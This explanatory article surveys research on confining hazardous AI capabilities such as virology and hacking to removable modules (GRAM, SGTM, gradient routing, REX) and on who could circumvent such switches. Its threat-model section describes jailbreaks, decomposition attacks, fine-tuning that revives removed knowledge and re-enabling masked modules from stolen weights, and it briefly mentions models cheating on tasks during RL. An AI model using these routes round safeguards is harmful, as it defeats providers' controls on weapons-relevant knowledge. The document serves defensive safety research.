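# AI models with switchable dangerous-capability modules, and who controls the switch

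## What does it mean to put a dangerous skill behind a switch?

A switchable capability module is a part of an AI model that holds one hazardous skill, such as advanced virology or offensive hacking, and that the model's provider can turn off for most users and on for a vetted few. Such modules exist in research models. The commercial chatbots most people use also have switches, but these are outside the model, in screening software and account permissions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a way of building modules that the firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Anthropic says there that it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

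A switch is appealing because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a vaccine laboratory asks a chatbot which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is a routine question for the laboratory, because vaccines work by training the immune system on such features. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it would ask the same thing, perhaps in the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to illustrate a decomposition attack, in which the attacker breaks a plainly harmful request into a series of mundane technical ones.

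A researcher and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words. A system that reads only the request has to guess the purpose from words the asker chose, and an attacker can always type "I work at a vaccine laboratory". So wherever the provider draws the line, it turns away some researchers and helps some attackers. Interpreting requests more accurately would not fully solve this, because beneficial and dangerous work overlap. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash.

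Wybitul would instead verify each user's identity or institutional affiliation and give them access only to the categories of knowledge that match their credentials. The provider therefore needs a way to switch access to each category on and off.

### What is inside a model

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one node of the network affects another, and people use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. The parameters determine how the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from a stretch of text.

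Developers set these numbers by training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is further training on a smaller, more specific body of data, such as a collection of radiological images. It costs far less, so people who could never afford to pretrain a model can afford to fine-tune one.

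Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average loss over a set of virology papers roughly measures how much virology the model has learned. If a virology module works as intended, turning it off raises the loss on those papers and leaves the loss on everything else unchanged.

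Fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, or it can leave them fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The most common type is LoRA. A provider can keep one copy of the main model and attach different adapters for different customers, so an adapter could serve as a switchable part.

Another candidate is the mixture of experts, in which a layer of the model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The name is a bit misleading, since nobody assigns the experts their subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on GRAM, notes that the specialisation which emerges by itself in such models does not separate subjects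 reliably, so there is usually no virology expert to remove. The design does, however, provide a set of containers that a developer can add to, address individually and take out.

### Four places for the switch

A developer can put the switch in the training data by leaving out hazardous text before pretraining starts. Any hazardous knowledge the model still has comes from text the filter missed or from what it can piece together from related subjects. But filtering produces one model with one fixed set of skills, so a provider who wants a version with advanced virology for a biosecurity laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to pretrain twice.

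The switch can also control a module in the model's weights. The developer trains the model on the hazardous text but steers what it learns from that text into a chosen set of parameters, which form the module. The parameters that stay active for every user are the core. With the module off, the core should behave like a model that never saw the hazardous text.

The switch can also be the model's trained behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and people can get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but it often achieves about the same result as training the model to refuse. Roland and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples rapidly restored the "removed" capability.

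The last place to put the switch is the service around the model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read the requests and answers, and each account's permissions determine which classifiers apply to it. When a biology classifier flags an exchange with Anthropic's model Fable 5, for example, the service passes the request to a less capable model. The model's weights do not change. Fable 5.2, the general-release model, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

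Across these four places, the more thoroughly a control removes a skill, the less convenient it is to change. A provider can change an account permission in seconds, separately for each customer, but the skill stays intact in the weights. Filtering the pretraining data keeps the skill out of the weights, but reversing that decision requires another pretraining run. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) observe that current safeguards vary between users only outside the weights. They distinguish a filter, which withholds the output of an intact capability, from a gate, which removes the capability from the computation.

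Existing account tiers also lack fine control. A tier normally covers a whole model and a whole account, so according to Roland and colleagues, the user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker across the board. The hope is that modules can combine the fine control of a permission with nearly the thoroughness of filtering.

### Masked and deleted modules

Turning a module off can mean masking it, which leaves it in the weights but keeps it from contributing to the output, or deleting it from a particular copy of the model.

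In a simple modular design, each layer computes a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, or masked. Roland and colleagues also tried values in between, and found that raising a module's m from 0 to 1 brought its capability back up to the level of an ordinary model while the core's performance stayed the same. So restoring a masked skill requires only a change of setting, with no training or data.

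Deleting the module means removing its parameters from the file. Someone who can only type prompts gets the same output whether the module is deleted or masked, because adding zero times a module is the same as adding nothing. But someone who can reach the weights, or the software that runs them, can turn a masked module back on by changing a setting. If the module has been deleted, they have to retrain the model in the skill, which takes suitable data and computing power, or get the missing parameters from someone who has them.

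Many designs let the operator either switch a skill off temporarily or remove it permanently. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), each source of training text gets its own fixed, pseudo-random selection of neurons. To disable what the model learned from a source, the operator can leave those neurons out when running the model, which keeps every weight unchanged, or permanently set their parameters to zero.

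Deleting a skill from one copy of a model, though, doesn't delete it from any other copies. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, move hazardous knowledge into newly added experts of a mixture-of-experts model. They then cut those experts out of the version for public release and keep them in the version for authorised users. They can also put the experts back, as they do in one step of their procedure, which removes the experts, cleans up the remaining parameters and rejoins the two for further training. Deleting the experts from the public copy therefore takes the skill away from people who have only that copy, while the developer keeps it.

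Deleting a module also removes only what was in that module. Jin and colleagues found that some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parameters that all tokens share, so they needed the clean-up. A provider can truthfully report that it has deleted a module while still serving a model that has some of the skill.

### Counting capability profiles

A capability profile is the list of capabilities that are on for a given user or deployment. The core is always on, so profiles differ only in which restricted categories are on. Roland and colleagues used four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each can be switched on or off independently, which gives 16 possible profiles, from all four off to all four on.

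With n categories there are 2ⁿ profiles, so four categories give sixteen and ten give 1,024. The paper's formula is 2ᴺ⁻¹ because its N includes the core. Data filtering would need a separate pretraining run for each profile, so four categories would take sixteen runs, while the modular method needs one.

The number sixteen deserves some caution because, in their main comparison, Roland and colleagues trained filtered models for only five of the profiles: the one with everything off and the four with a single category on. The saving they report is therefore fivefold. They also found that turning on all four modules at once left performance on the retained subjects intact, which supports the larger count but is much weaker evidence than a comparison of all sixteen profiles with sixteen filtered models. A provider may not need sixteen profiles. If its customers are the general public, some security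 firms and some biology laboratories, three profiles are enough, and training three filtered models is expensive but not unreasonable. The exponential count matters most when customers need many different combinations.

### Who might try to undo it

Whether a switch is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it, and a serious scheme has to consider at least five parties.

An ordinary user has query access, meaning they can send requests and read answers. Refusals and classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, lies about the user's purpose, and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. A prompt cannot change the setting on a masked module, but it can supply knowledge. When Roland and colleagues announced their method on the forum LessWrong, people discussed whether a capable model could re-derive what it was missing, for instance from a large amount of virology text in the prompt.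 One person replied that a provider hosting the model could monitor for this, and that an attacker who has to supply the material is worse off than one who finds it already in the weights.

A customer with fine-tuning rights can do more. Some providers train the model on examples that customers upload, which lets customers change the weights without ever holding them. Fine-tuning easily weakens refusals. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can also revive unlearned knowledge, even when the new data are unrelated to the hazardous subject. Vanagas and colleagues restrict all their claims to users with query access, because their kind of gating does not survive changes to the weights. With a module, much depends on whether it is active during the customer's training. If it is off, the customer has to teach the core the skill almost from scratch.

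Someone with weight access has a copy of the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. The service layer no longer restricts this person, since the classifiers and account system stay on the provider's computers. The holder can train away the refusals and turn a masked module back on. Of the switches inside a model, only filtering and deletion still hinder the holder, and how much they do depends on how hard it is to teach the model the skill again.

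An insider, such as an employee who can edit the provider's configuration, may be able to unlock a module just by giving an account a profile it should not have. Deleting the module from the public copy doesn't prevent this, because the full copy is on the provider's own machines. Modules may also make theft easier in one respect, since a module is much smaller than the model it belongs to. If the matching core is already public, an outsider needs only the module.

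None of these mechanisms restrains the provider. It can turn a skill on for its own staff, a favoured customer or a government, and it can turn one down without telling anybody. In 2026 Anthropic planned to make its new models less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. It described the policy in the models' system card, a document it publishes about its own products. After what the blogger Simon Willison called a huge outcry, the company apologised and made the limit visible, so that users now see when a flagged request goes to a weaker model.

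## How can a skill be confined to a removable part during training?

Ordinary training spreads every subject across the whole network, so no set of parameters ends up holding only virology. In each training step, the model first predicts the tokens in a batch of text (the forward pass). The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate each parameter's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly (the backward pass). Finally, it adjusts each parameter by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. A virology paper therefore changes almost every parameter in the model, and so does a recipe or a court opinion.

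To confine a skill to a removable part during training, a developer has to limit which parameters take part in the forward pass or which ones are updated after it.

### From separate experts to masked gradients

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that carry information between tokens and feedforward layers that process each token separately. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every feedforward layer with eight feedforward networks of equal size, called experts, one for each of eight kinds of text, such as news, medical papers and Reddit comments. Each training document's label determined which expert it trained, so a medical paper trained the medical expert and none of the other seven.

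Removing an expert worked fairly well. In Gururangan and colleagues' smallest model, disabling the expert for a kind of text raised the average perplexity on that text from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without the text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) But every document still trained the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), so they warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the material.

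DEMix has a more serious problem with small subjects. It has no shared feedforward core, so each expert has to learn ordinary language again from its own documents. The medical expert could do that because it had billions of words of medical papers, but hazardous subjects are usually a tiny part of the training data.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, kept the whole network active in the forward pass and changed the backward pass instead. In simplified form, the update becomes:

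new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient

The developer adds some neurons to the model, trains only those neurons on the hazardous text, and deletes them at the end of training. For each text, a mask assigns every parameter a 1 if it should learn from that text or a 0 if it shouldn't. The whole network still helps to predict a passage of virology, but only the added neurons learn from it.

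Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the model's general performance at least as much as its performance on virology. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it briefly on two virology examples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text, which suggests that the method had separated the subject to some degree, though crudely.

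In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the earlier method's drawback to where it applies the mask. That method masks the gradients of activations, the numbers that neurons pass to the next layer. Because the backward pass runs through these activations, masking there also distorts the gradients of parameters earlier in the network. The earlier method also lets the hazardous text update some weights outside the removable part. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those outside the removable part to zero. When the text is known to be harmless, SGTM also turns off the removable part in the forward pass, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

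A test of SGTM removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. After deletion, the model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less compute. For two models trained on filtered data, the equivalent reductions were 95% and 96%. On general knowledge, the SGTM model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for one that also removed the neighbouring subjects.

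SGTM made a good public model but a poor restricted one. With the biology part kept, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, so a vetted biologist would have gained very little from access to it. Shilov and colleagues reduced this shortfall to 30% by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text update some of the shared weights. Deleting the part then removed somewhat less biology knowledge, leaving the model as good at biology as one trained with 88% less compute.

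### How GRAM trains the core and the modules

GRAM, by Roland and colleagues, is designed to make both versions of the model perform well. It combines DEMix's labelled parts with masked gradients and adds a large core that is active for all text. Each feedforward layer adds the outputs of the modules that are on to the core's output, as in the sum given earlier. Each module's network is much smaller than the core's. The core also includes everything outside the feedforward layers, such as attention and embeddings. GRAM has no learned router, so the label on the data determines which modules take part.

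The core is active and learns on every batch of general text. Sometimes the software also turns on one module, picked at random, which learns from the batch too. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

When the model trains on a batch of virology data, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The other modules stay off and don't change.

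Three settings control the process. Roland and colleagues call the restricted text "auxiliary", and two of the names come from that.

| Setting | What it controls | Children's stories | 800M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | Probability that a restricted batch also updates the core | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Probability that a general batch also activates and trains a random module | 0.5 | 0.2 |
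| Auxiliary factor | How often restricted text is sampled, relative to its normal share | 1 | 3, or 4 for code |

### The compute ratio

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, because the same rise can mean a lot on one subject and little on another. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on each subject throughout its training and fit a curve to it:

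L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted to the subject. Running the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline had any particular loss. The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the fitted curve for virology is L(s) = 10 × s^(−0.125), and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.16. Another model has a loss of 3.45 on the same text, which the baseline reached at step (10/3.45)⁸, or about 4,980. The compute ratio is 4,980/10,000, or about 0.5.

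In this example, a loss only 9% higher halves the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training, not that it has lost half its knowledge of virology. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model ends up predicting this text better than the baseline.

The ratio also has the weaknesses of loss as a measure. None of the GRAM results come from asking a model to plan an experiment or find a software flaw. Shilov and colleagues had the same limitation because they judged their models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Loss usually predicts performance on tasks quite well, but a provider can't tell from a modest rise in loss on virology papers how much less the model would help someone make a weapon.

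### Isolation is a dial

GRAM lets the core learn from some hazardous text, including about half of the virology batches when the auxiliary spread is 0.5. A provider that deletes the virology module can therefore say that the remaining model predicts virology text about as badly as a model that never trained on it, but not that the remaining model never trained on virology.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of auxiliary spread in a small model trained on children's stories, where each module holds one topic. When they raised the spread from 0 to 1, with core robustness fixed at 0.5, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off. Letting restricted text train the core thus improved the model in all three cases, including on the topics that switching off a module was meant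 to remove.

Core robustness works best at settings from 0.4 to 0.8, where the core's ratio is about 0.93 whether or not a module is on. At 0, the modules never train on general text, so turning one on disrupts the core and lowers its ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. At 1, the core always trains alongside a module and comes to depend on having one, so its ratio drops to 0.79 when it runs alone.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes an alternative method that doesn't block gradients. The paper argues that giving each source its own parameters stops the model from learning across sources, so its method has both neurons tied to each source and a shared set that every document trains. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in that source's neurons, because updates from other text interfere with them less there. In a one-billion-parameter model trained on about six million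 Wikipedia articles, turning off an article's neurons mostly removed the facts found only in that article and kept those it shared with other articles.

The objection applies to strict masking, and much less to GRAM, whose auxiliary spread lets restricted text train the core. The two methods also suit different jobs. If every virology paper counts as its own source, the shared neurons learn what the papers have in common, which is most of what a virology module should contain. A developer could instead treat all of virology as one source, which is closer to the paper's other test, the removal of the Harry Potter books.

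### Children's stories

The first full test used two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues restricted the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics made up the general data. The model had 26 million parameters, and each module held about 6% of them.

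The researchers compared GRAM with five filtered models, one with no restricted topics and four with one restricted topic each. They also tried adapters, training a base model on the general stories, freezing it, and then training one LoRA adapter per restricted topic. The table gives average compute ratios for restricted topics that were switched on ("kept") and switched off ("removed").

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics |
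|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Removing a topic should lower the model's score on it to that of a filtered model, which never saw the topic. GRAM achieved this, scoring 0.77 on removed topics compared with the filtered model's 0.78. Both scores are high because a story about aliens is still mostly a children's story, and the other 44 topics teach the model what those stories are like. DEMix scored low on removed topics only because it scored low on everything.

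The generated stories show the same thing. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model wrote that he found a glowing object in his yard and then a small alien, while with the module off, it wrote that he saw tiny robots working in the fields. The second story still made sense, but it didn't use aliens, the obvious explanation for the noise.

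Roland and colleagues then increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on kept topics. On removed topics it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising modestly with the number of topics. So GRAM can handle many categories at once, at least when they are as easy to tell apart as story topics.

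### Four real subjects

The main test used a model with 800 million parameters. Its general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted categories were the ones named earlier, with Lisp as the niche programming language. Each had about 40 million tokens, or about a quarter of one per cent of the data. The general data included ordinary scientific papers so that a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are formatted.

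Models trained with GRAM or adapters performed close to data-filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With the virology part on, the compute ratio on virology was about 0.98 for the GRAM model and 0.95 for the adapter model. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed subject restored about as little of the skill as it did in a filtered model.

Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when the module was turned off. In a sentence about nuclear fission, the loss rose on words such as "fission" and "scission" and barely changed on ordinary words. A well-separated module should produce this pattern, though they chose their example sentences to illustrate it. The separation may be much less clean, or impossible, where a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

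GRAM's advantage over adapters is smaller than it once seemed. An earlier abstract, in which Roland and colleagues still called the method GR-MoE, said it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later version, the two do about equally well in the main test. That test favours adapters, because each one had only a small amount of text to learn and adapters may lack the capacity for much more. The results depended on whether the removable parts trained together with the core or afterwards, while the shape of those parts doesn't seem to matter. In 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and built the add-ons for the frozen base as small feedforward networks, and neither swap changed the results much.

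GRAM's modules can all be on at once without harming the kept subjects, but turning on all four adapters made the model worse in every category. This difference matters for a customer such as a national laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM's result is a little surprising because GRAM never trains with more than one module on when all the data have labels, and Roland and colleagues don't yet have a clear explanation for it.

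### When half the labels are missing

The tests so far assume that every document has the right label. Pretraining datasets are too large to label by hand, so developers use automatic classifiers, which miss some hazardous text and flag some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

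Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained 400-million-parameter models on the result. For filtering and adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so they trained the core on half of the virology text. For GRAM, they turned on every module for unlabelled text and updated all the parameters.

With all the restricted modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM therefore removed the subjects much more thoroughly than filtering, which researchers usually treat as the gold standard, but it did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against filtering's 0.99. This result required much smaller modules, at 1.25% of the size of the baseline's feedforward layers instead of 10%, so the models differ from those in the main test.

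It seems odd that a model which trains on all the hazardous text should end up knowing less of it than one that trains on half. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that they call absorption. It has three steps:

1. The labelled virology text builds useful virology features in the removable part.
2. When unlabelled virology text comes along, those features are active and already help to predict it.
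3. Less error is then left to correct, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the subject.

Filtering can't benefit from absorption, because the filtered model has no virology part to take up what the filter missed. DEMix can't either, because it activates one expert at a time and sends unlabelled virology text to the general expert, so the virology expert is never trained on it. When Cloud and colleagues tried DEMix with some labels missing, removing the expert for the unwanted stories made the model better at predicting them.

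Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing only the token "California" to a single position in its internal vectors. Related tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a skill leaks outside the removable part. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. The leak also shrank as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The gradients showed that unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the Spanish part. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so update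 size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Roland and colleagues haven't directly tested whether absorption explains their result. Another open question is what happens when the labelling errors aren't random. A classifier is most likely to miss hazardous text that differs from its training examples, such as a dangerous method described in an otherwise ordinary paper on farm animals. That text may also differ from what the virology module was trained on, in which case the module would absorb less of it.

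An online essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that routing gives a model an easier place to store dangerous facts, provided that the removable part is large enough to hold them. One reader replied that leading developers care most about general performance, which routing reduces somewhat, and that filtering probably works better once the labels are nearly complete. The GRAM results support part of each view. With complete labels, GRAM removes dangerous capabilities no better than filtering does, and its main advantage is the lower cost of serving several capability profiles. When labels are poor, as they normally are, it removes far more than filtering for a small loss of general performance.

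### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A method that works in small models can fail in large ones, so Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes. The general text grew with model size, from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion, and the restricted text stayed at 1% of that amount. At each size they trained one model with GRAM, one with adapters, and one on filtered data that still included virology.

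GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering throughout. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, which it can get from the general text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement comes from facts about the subject, which it misses when the subject is removed.

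This trend is encouraging, but the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. When the virology module is deleted, a larger model falls further behind its own baseline than a smaller model does, but it still predicts virology text better. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a falling ratio doesn't ensure that its ability stays below any particular level.

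In the largest model, with 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score when virology is kept jumps well above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they ran the training. To save memory, the software splits each large batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. They believe that in the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text got mixed into the modules' updates and diluted them. They made up for this by sampling restricted text three or four times as often as normal. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they kept the gradients separate but didn't reduce the extra sampling, so the model learned virology better than they intended.

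A test at 200 million parameters supports the explanation. Keeping the gradients separate raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed subjects at about 0.70. So the jump doesn't show that modules get better at holding knowledge as models grow, and it probably doesn't distort the trend in removal. The evidence is still thin for the largest models, because each kind of model was trained only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion.

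Nobody has published a test of GRAM at the scale of a leading commercial model. Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Their models were also only pretrained, whereas commercial models are trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. For instance, if the virology module is on while the model is trained to answer biology questions, the core may learn some virology unless the developer masks those gradients too. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used gradient routing after pretraining, on adapters added to models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used it to remove unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, rather than dangerous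 knowledge.

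## Can a removable part be added to a model that is already trained?

GRAM and SGTM have to be in place when pretraining begins, because they steer knowledge into chosen parameters as the model learns it. Few developers will restart a training run that took months, and their existing models learned virology in the same weights as cookery and case law. A developer can try to move such a model's hazardous knowledge into a new part and then remove that part. If the model never learned a hazardous subject, the developer can train a separate part on it and add that part to the model.

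### Why not delete the experts that are already there?

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, but deleting the experts that handle virology is difficult because an ordinary model of this kind doesn't seem to divide its experts by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by how the router assigned them to experts, and the groups were things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A virology paper and a court opinion both contain all of these, so both use experts from all over the model. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts that mattered most for a subject, the ordinary model's scores in that subject fell by more than 10 percentage points.

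EMO's pretraining adds a rule: all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. Groups of experts then formed around subjects such as health and US politics, and keeping a quarter of the experts lowered performance by only about 1 point.

They also applied the rule late, for 50 billion tokens, to an ordinary model that had already trained on a trillion. With only a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the model that had followed the rule throughout lost 1.4. About 5% more training therefore made a finished model considerably more modular, though less so than one trained under the rule from the start.

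Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider could make biomedical experts available only in some situations. But they tested how well a group of experts works alone, and a provider would need to know how much biological knowledge remains in the rest of the model.

Another approach is to search a finished model for the components behind a skill and cut them. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) describes one such method and points out that GRAM and similar approaches already provide the region this method has to search for.

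### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead create new experts and try to move the hazardous knowledge into them. Their method, REX, needs a trained mixture-of-experts model, hazardous text (they used the biology and hacking texts that accompany WMDP) and general text (they used educational web pages). They tested it on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. Each layer has 256 experts in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and 128 in Gemma 4, and the router picks eight of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer.

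To decide what goes into the new experts, the software counts how often the router picks each existing expert on the two kinds of text:

difference = frequency on hazardous text − frequency on general text

Suppose the router picks expert A for 9% of hazardous tokens and 8% of general ones, and expert B for 5% and 1%. Expert B is the better one to copy because the difference between its two rates is larger (4 percentage points, against 1 for expert A), even though the router picks expert A more often for hazardous tokens. In each layer, the software copies the eight experts with the largest differences, together with the numbers that the router uses to score them.

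It then scales the eight originals down to between 0.3 and 0.7 of full strength, depending on the model and subject. At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens, but setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

The training that follows uses rules borrowed from SGTM. Among the experts, hazardous text can update only the new ones and general text only the original ones, and the software masks the new experts when it processes general text. Both kinds of text update the router, but attention, the embeddings and the other parameters that all tokens share stay frozen. This is meant to make the original experts gradually forget virology, since they no longer train on it.

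In four of the six runs (three models, two subjects), Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero. The new experts therefore stayed exactly as the software had copied them, and hazardous text trained only the router. "Moving" the knowledge in these runs meant copying it once and then letting the original experts forget it.

Two additions to the loss teach the router where to send each kind of text. The mass loss depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

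mass loss on hazardous text = λₕ × max(0, τₕ − z)

mass loss on general text = λₛ × max(0, z − τₛ)

For Qwen3.5, τₕ is 0.75, τₛ is 0.02, λₕ is 6 and λₛ is 1. If the new experts get 60% of the weight on a batch of virology data, they are 0.15 short of τₕ, so the penalty is 6 × 0.15, or 0.9. The penalty is zero once they get 75% or more.

A small share of the weight is still not zero. An expert that makes the top eight takes part in the computation even if its weight is tiny, and once training is over, nothing hides the new experts from general text. The rank loss therefore compares the router's scores directly. For each general token, it is

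rank loss = max(0, δ − (s − t))

Here s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, t is the highest score among the new ones, and δ is 0.1. The loss reaches zero only when the highest-scoring new expert is at least 0.1 below s, the cut-off for being picked.

On biology text, this training raised the new experts' share of the routing weight from 17–27% to 65–76%. On hacking text, the share reached only 35–47%, probably because there was much less of it to train on.

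The developer then cuts out the new experts, saves them, and cleans up the remaining model with an unlearning method called RMU. It works on the hidden state, the vector that represents a token partway through the network, and minimises

average of ‖v − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖v − v₀‖² over general tokens

where v is the hidden state, v₀ is what it was before the clean-up, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to general text. This pushes the model's representation of hazardous text towards a meaningless point and keeps its representation of general text roughly where it was.

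Finally, the developer puts the new experts back for post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and removes them again before release. The router sends most of the biology in the instruction data to the new experts, so removing them also removes much of what the model learned from it. The public version still regains some of the skill, but less than models that rely on unlearning alone.

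### The cut removes less than the clean-up

After the clean-up, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them. Guessing would get 25%. This drop of 48.4 points was the largest of the six drops. In biology, Intern-S2 dropped 32.3 points and Gemma 4 dropped 37.4, while the drops in hacking ranged from 9.5 to 26.6 points. Removing the experts in the biology run also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 2.9 points.

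That last figure understates the damage, because the version with the new experts attached had already lost some general knowledge. The public version of Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points below the original model on MMLU. More than half of that loss came from ten neighbouring subjects in biology and health, where its score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. In all other subjects, it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing hacking knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its MMLU score by only 2.4 points, but its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

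Jin and colleagues also measured the two steps separately. In the table, "clean-up only" means applying RMU to the original model without adding or cutting any experts. All figures are WMDP scores, in per cent, before post-training.

| Model and subject | Original | Cut only | Clean-up only | Cut and clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
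| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
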